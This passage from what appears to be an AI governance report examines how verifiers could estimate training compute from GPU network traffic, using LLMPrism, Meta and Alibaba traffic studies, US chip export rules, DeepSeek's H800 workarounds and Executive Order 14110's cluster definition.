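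A verifier could also estimate the amount of training by adding up the hours in which a classifier flagged each GPU as training and multiplying by the GPU's typical speed. This avoids having to know the number of tokens per step, but small errors add up across a large data centre. Suppose 100,000 GPUs are only serving models and the classifier wrongly flags 3% of their time. At 400 trillion FLOP per second per GPU, the verifier would falsely record about 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training each month, and the total would pass the EU threshold after a little over three months. Combining many windows for each GPU would reduce the error if the mistakes were random, but would help less if the classifier repeatedly mistook the same kind of serving for training.

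The verifier would also still have to group the flagged GPUs into runs, which Rahman and Tajdari didn't try to do.

### An experiment on size

To test size estimates, researchers would have to estimate the compute of many training runs from the counters alone, then compare the estimates with the true values. Eight servers with eight GPUs each would be enough for a first attempt if they had both NVLink and a fast network between servers. A hundred half-hour runs would take 3,200 GPU-hours, about 27 times as many as Rahman and Tajdari used. At Lucid Computing's illustrative price of $2 to $4 per GPU-hour, the runs would cost $6,400 to $12,800.

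Longer runs usually have both more traffic and more compute, so an estimator could appear to work well while measuring little more than time. To prevent this, the researchers could include pairs of runs with nearly the same byte count but very different compute, by changing the number of tokens per replica per step. Other pairs could have the same compute but different traffic, because they use different number formats, sharding methods or intervals between exchanges. The researchers should also turn in-network reduction on for some runs and off for others.

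Researchers could then compare several estimates of the same run. The simplest would use only the number of GPUs, the running time and typical utilisation. A second would add a single byte total, a third would use separate byte counts for NVLink, PCIe and the network, and a fourth would also use the developer's declared model size and batch size. Byte counters would be worth collecting for this purpose only if they made the estimate more accurate than the simplest one. The Commission's 30% tolerance would be a reasonable target for the error, and the researchers should also count how often each estimate put a run on the wrong side of a chosen threshold.

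The experiment would also test whether traffic reveals how the GPUs are grouped. In some runs, all 64 GPUs would train one model. In others, eight groups of eight would each train a separate model of the same size. With one replica per GPU, the ring formula predicts total gradient traffic per step of 126 times the gradient's size for the single run and 112 times for the eight separate ones. The researchers could measure how much a record of senders and receivers helps distinguish the two arrangements.

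For the final test, a second team would try to train a good model while making its compute look as small as possible. The first team shouldn't see the second team's training configurations while building its estimator. Both teams would have to measure the quality of the finished model, since a developer gains little by hiding a run that produces a useless model.

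## What production clusters and export rules have shown

Nobody has run that experiment, but one cloud operator already does part of it by working out which GPUs are training together. Governments have tried to regulate interconnect directly by setting thresholds on link speed.

### Finding the training jobs in a cloud

Companies that rent out GPUs often don't know what their customers run on them, because customers keep their job settings private. This makes slow jobs hard to diagnose. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren et al., 2025) describes a system that recovers many of these settings from network traffic alone. The system has run since October 2024 on a training platform with hundreds of users.

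LLMPrism uses flow records, which the operator collects at the switches. Each record gives the sender, receiver, size, start time and duration of one transfer. The system takes about a minute of records and puts any two GPUs that exchanged data into the same group. If A sent data to B and B sent data to C, all three go in the same group. It then merges any groups that occupy exactly the same set of servers.

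LLMPrism's merging step matters because traffic inside a server doesn't pass through the switches. In Meta's 405B run, each server's eight GPUs held different slices of the model, and each GPU exchanged gradients and pipeline data only with GPUs holding the same slice. Flow records alone would show eight separate groups of 2,048 GPUs. Each group would seem to have performed about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the EU threshold. All eight groups cover the same 2,048 servers, so LLMPrism would merge them into one job with 16,384 GPUs.

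In a test on a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, the system found 19 jobs from one minute of records, and the customers running them confirmed the result.

LLMPrism also infers how each job divides its work. It splits the flows between two GPUs into training steps by looking for long gaps, then counts the different flow sizes within each step. Pipeline transfers are all the same size, while a gradient exchange usually breaks up into flows of several sizes. On five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, this rule correctly classified 96% of communicating GPU pairs from one minute of records. Some gradient pairs looked like pipeline pairs, but gradient traffic must link all the GPUs in a data-parallel group, and using this fact to correct the errors raised accuracy to 100%.

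Each training step ends when its gradient exchange ends, so the system can use these exchanges to build a timeline of the run. Jiang, Ren and colleagues compared this timeline with the training software's logs for one 1,024-GPU job and found an error of at most 0.3%.

### Cluster size from senders and receivers

One accelerator's byte count is almost useless for working out how many others took part. Even the total over all accelerators barely differs between one run on 1,024 accelerators and 16 runs on 64 each. Flow records would show one group in the first case and 16 in the second.

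A verifier who knows the size of a group of GPUs and how long it trained can calculate the compute with the Commission's hardware formula. At 400 trillion FLOP per second per GPU, a group of 1,024 would take about nine months to reach the EU threshold, and one of 16,384 would take 18 days.

Compression does little to hide a group of GPUs, because a single small transfer is enough to link two of them. If Meta had split its training run across eight sites and cut the traffic between them 10,000-fold, complete flow records would still show that the sites were linked.

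Synchronising rarely hides a training run better. With 100 inner steps of six seconds each, the sites could go ten minutes without exchanging anything, and the run would look like eight unrelated jobs in most one-minute samples. A verifier could keep records for longer, but a stray connection would then be more likely to link two unrelated jobs. Replicas that exchange updates through cloud storage, as in Covenant-72B, are also hard to link because they never contact each other directly. Linking them through the storage service would link them to its other users too.

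A group's membership can also change during a run. Liao and colleagues cite an estimate that failures in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would come less than 30 minutes apart on average, even if each link lasted five years. If the developer keeps replacing servers, a verifier who counts every GPU that ever joined the group will overestimate its size.

### Where this method fails

A job that fits inside one server produces no flows for LLMPrism to detect. A 72-GPU job on a GB200 NVL72 system could therefore go undetected, though a job that small would take years to reach a legal threshold.

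The merging rule can also make mistakes. Two jobs that each use half the GPUs in the same servers would look like one job. A developer might also be able to prevent a merge by arranging a run so that its groups cover slightly different servers.

LLMPrism checks only for data and pipeline parallelism. Expert traffic varies in size with the text, so the system would probably misclassify it as gradient traffic. This error wouldn't affect the size of the group, but it could make the timeline inaccurate.

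More seriously, LLMPrism assumes that every group is training a model, which is reasonable only on a training platform. In *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training at Scale*, Huang, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe ByteDance's recommendation systems, in which machines fetch pieces of a model from a shared set of parameter servers. One serving system had 300 parameter servers and 124 machines using them, and a training system had 124 parameter servers and 346 machines. Grouping by sender and receiver would probably find one large cluster in each case. The training machines also send updates back to the parameter servers, so a verifier would need the direction and size of the transfers to distinguish training from serving.

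ByteDance's system also switches to TCP when an RDMA connection fails. LLMPrism analyses only RDMA flows, so it would miss data sent over TCP.

Other customers wouldn't share their settings, so all the accuracy figures come from the platform's internal customers, none of whom was trying to hide anything. This kind of monitoring would suit a cloud company checking its customers, because the company controls the switches. But a developer with its own data centre also controls the switches, and could falsify flow records as easily as byte counts.

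### Traffic at Meta and Alibaba

*TopoOpt* (2022) found equally regular traffic in hundreds of training jobs on Meta's production clusters. Once a job started, it kept the same parallelism and synchronisation method, so its traffic repeated at every step. In six jobs on 8 to 128 GPUs, communication took up to 60% of step time.

Meta (2024) later reported that AI training involves far fewer data flows than ordinary data-centre work, and that these flows are large, repetitive and switch on and off within milliseconds. @Scale's *Alibaba HPN*, a summary of a talk on Alibaba's training network, similarly reports that general cloud computing generates millions of small flows, while each server training a language model produces a few periodic bursts of around 400 gigabits per second.

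These are peak rates, not volumes, and the timing of the bursts also depends on software. Gangidi, Miao and colleagues (2024) explain in *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* that Meta stopped using a standard congestion control method and relied on its communication library instead. A burst detector tuned on one company's cluster might therefore work poorly on another's.

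Most pairs of GPUs in a large run never communicate directly. In Meta's 405B configuration, a GPU using rings would exchange network traffic with about four others, two in its gradient ring and two in its pipeline. Only about 33,000 of the 134 million possible pairs, less than 0.1%, would therefore exchange network traffic directly.

Traffic patterns also recur during training. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) examined a real training run of an 18-billion-parameter model on 256 A100s. It found 65,870 cases of flows competing for the same links, but only 1,488 distinct patterns, so each appeared about 44 times on average. This repetition supports the idea that a tap could estimate total traffic fairly well from a small sample, at least for ordinary training.

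For *TopoOpt*, Meta also logged each job's duration, number of workers and total data transferred. Those are most of the measurements needed to test whether the size of a run can be inferred from the bytes it transfers. An operator that also logged each job's training compute could do much of this test on jobs it was already running.

### A speed threshold for exported chips

In October 2022, the United States used interconnect speed to decide which chips companies could sell to China without a licence. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted chips that met both of these conditions:

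- The chip could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, not counting volatile memory. This figure adds both directions and covers all the chip's links.
- The chip scored at least 4,800 for processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For example, 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second would be enough.

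Officials took both figures from the manufacturer's manuals or brochures, using the highest value it claimed. They didn't have to test chips or measure traffic, which makes a capacity rule much easier to enforce than a byte count. But the rule treated a chip the same whether it sent petabytes of data or was never used.

A chip had to meet both conditions to be restricted, so Nvidia could comply by slowing the links and leaving the processor alone. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* describes the A800 and H800 as versions of Nvidia's chips with reduced communication, built for the Chinese market. The H100's NVLink carries 900 gigabytes per second counting both directions, and the H800's carries 400. Adding 128 for PCIe brings the H800 to 528, which is below the threshold.

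### How DeepSeek worked around the slower links

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. According to its technical reports, the team adapted to the H800's slower NVLink by avoiding tensor parallelism and limiting each token to four servers. It also scheduled the work so that GPUs could compute while data was in transit, and set aside 20 of each GPU's 132 processing units for communication.

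Reserving 15% of the processing units leaves fewer for computation, but the total effect of the slower links is unknown because nobody trained the same model on H100s. A rough calculation suggests that the effect could have been small, even for a developer who changed nothing. Each GPU in Meta's 405B run sent 237 gigabytes of tensor traffic per step. At rated speeds, that takes about 0.5 seconds on an H100 and 1.2 seconds on an H800. If the GPUs did no computing during the extra 0.7 seconds, a six-second step would take about 11% longer.

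DeepSeek's response also shows a problem with regulating byte volume. The team changed which links carried its traffic, and a formula based on tensor traffic in H100 clusters would have missed the run almost entirely.

### Dropping the interconnect test

The United States abandoned this test after a year. In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it was removing "interconnect bandwidth" from the criteria for restricted chips. It had concluded that some chips outside the original rule were almost as useful for training AI models as the restricted ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around this criterion.

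The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets out the replacement. A data-centre chip falls into the most restricted category if its processing score is at least 4,800, or if the score is at least 1,600 and its performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area, is at least 5.92. The density threshold stops buyers from getting around the rule by combining many smaller chips.

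(The rule contradicts itself on this point. In a reply to a public comment, the bureau says it is keeping the transfer-rate criterion. But the rule removes the paragraph that contained it, and the press release confirms the removal.)

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had much less computing power than the H800 but restored NVLink to the H100's full speed. In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that it needed a US licence to sell China the H20 or other chips that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. This made interconnect part of US export policy again.

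The H800 shows that developers can work around a modest cut in link speed. It provides little evidence on whether byte counts can reveal the size of a run, because the export rule covered only a chip's capabilities when it left the factory.

### Defining a cluster by its network

Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, applied its networking threshold to whole clusters, meaning machines in one data centre that were "transitively connected" at more than 100 gigabits per second.

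"Transitively connected" means that machines count as one cluster if a chain of links joins them, even if they have no direct connection. LLMPrism groups GPUs similarly, but it uses the data they exchange, while the order used the network they were attached to. Under the order, a data centre running a hundred unrelated jobs on one network would have counted as a single cluster, whereas LLMPrism is meant to identify each job separately.

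To reach the order's computing threshold of 10^20 operations per second, a cluster would have needed around 100,000 H100s, each performing about 10^15 16-bit operations per second. That is six times as many H100s as Meta used for the 405B model.

A developer could also have stayed below the networking threshold without giving up much speed. Each GPU in Meta's run sent about 28 gigabytes between servers per step, counting gradients at the higher precision Meta used to sum them. A network port at exactly 100 gigabits per second, which is just within the limit, could send that in 2.2 seconds, well under the six seconds each step took. Splitting the machines between two data centres would have put them outside the definition.
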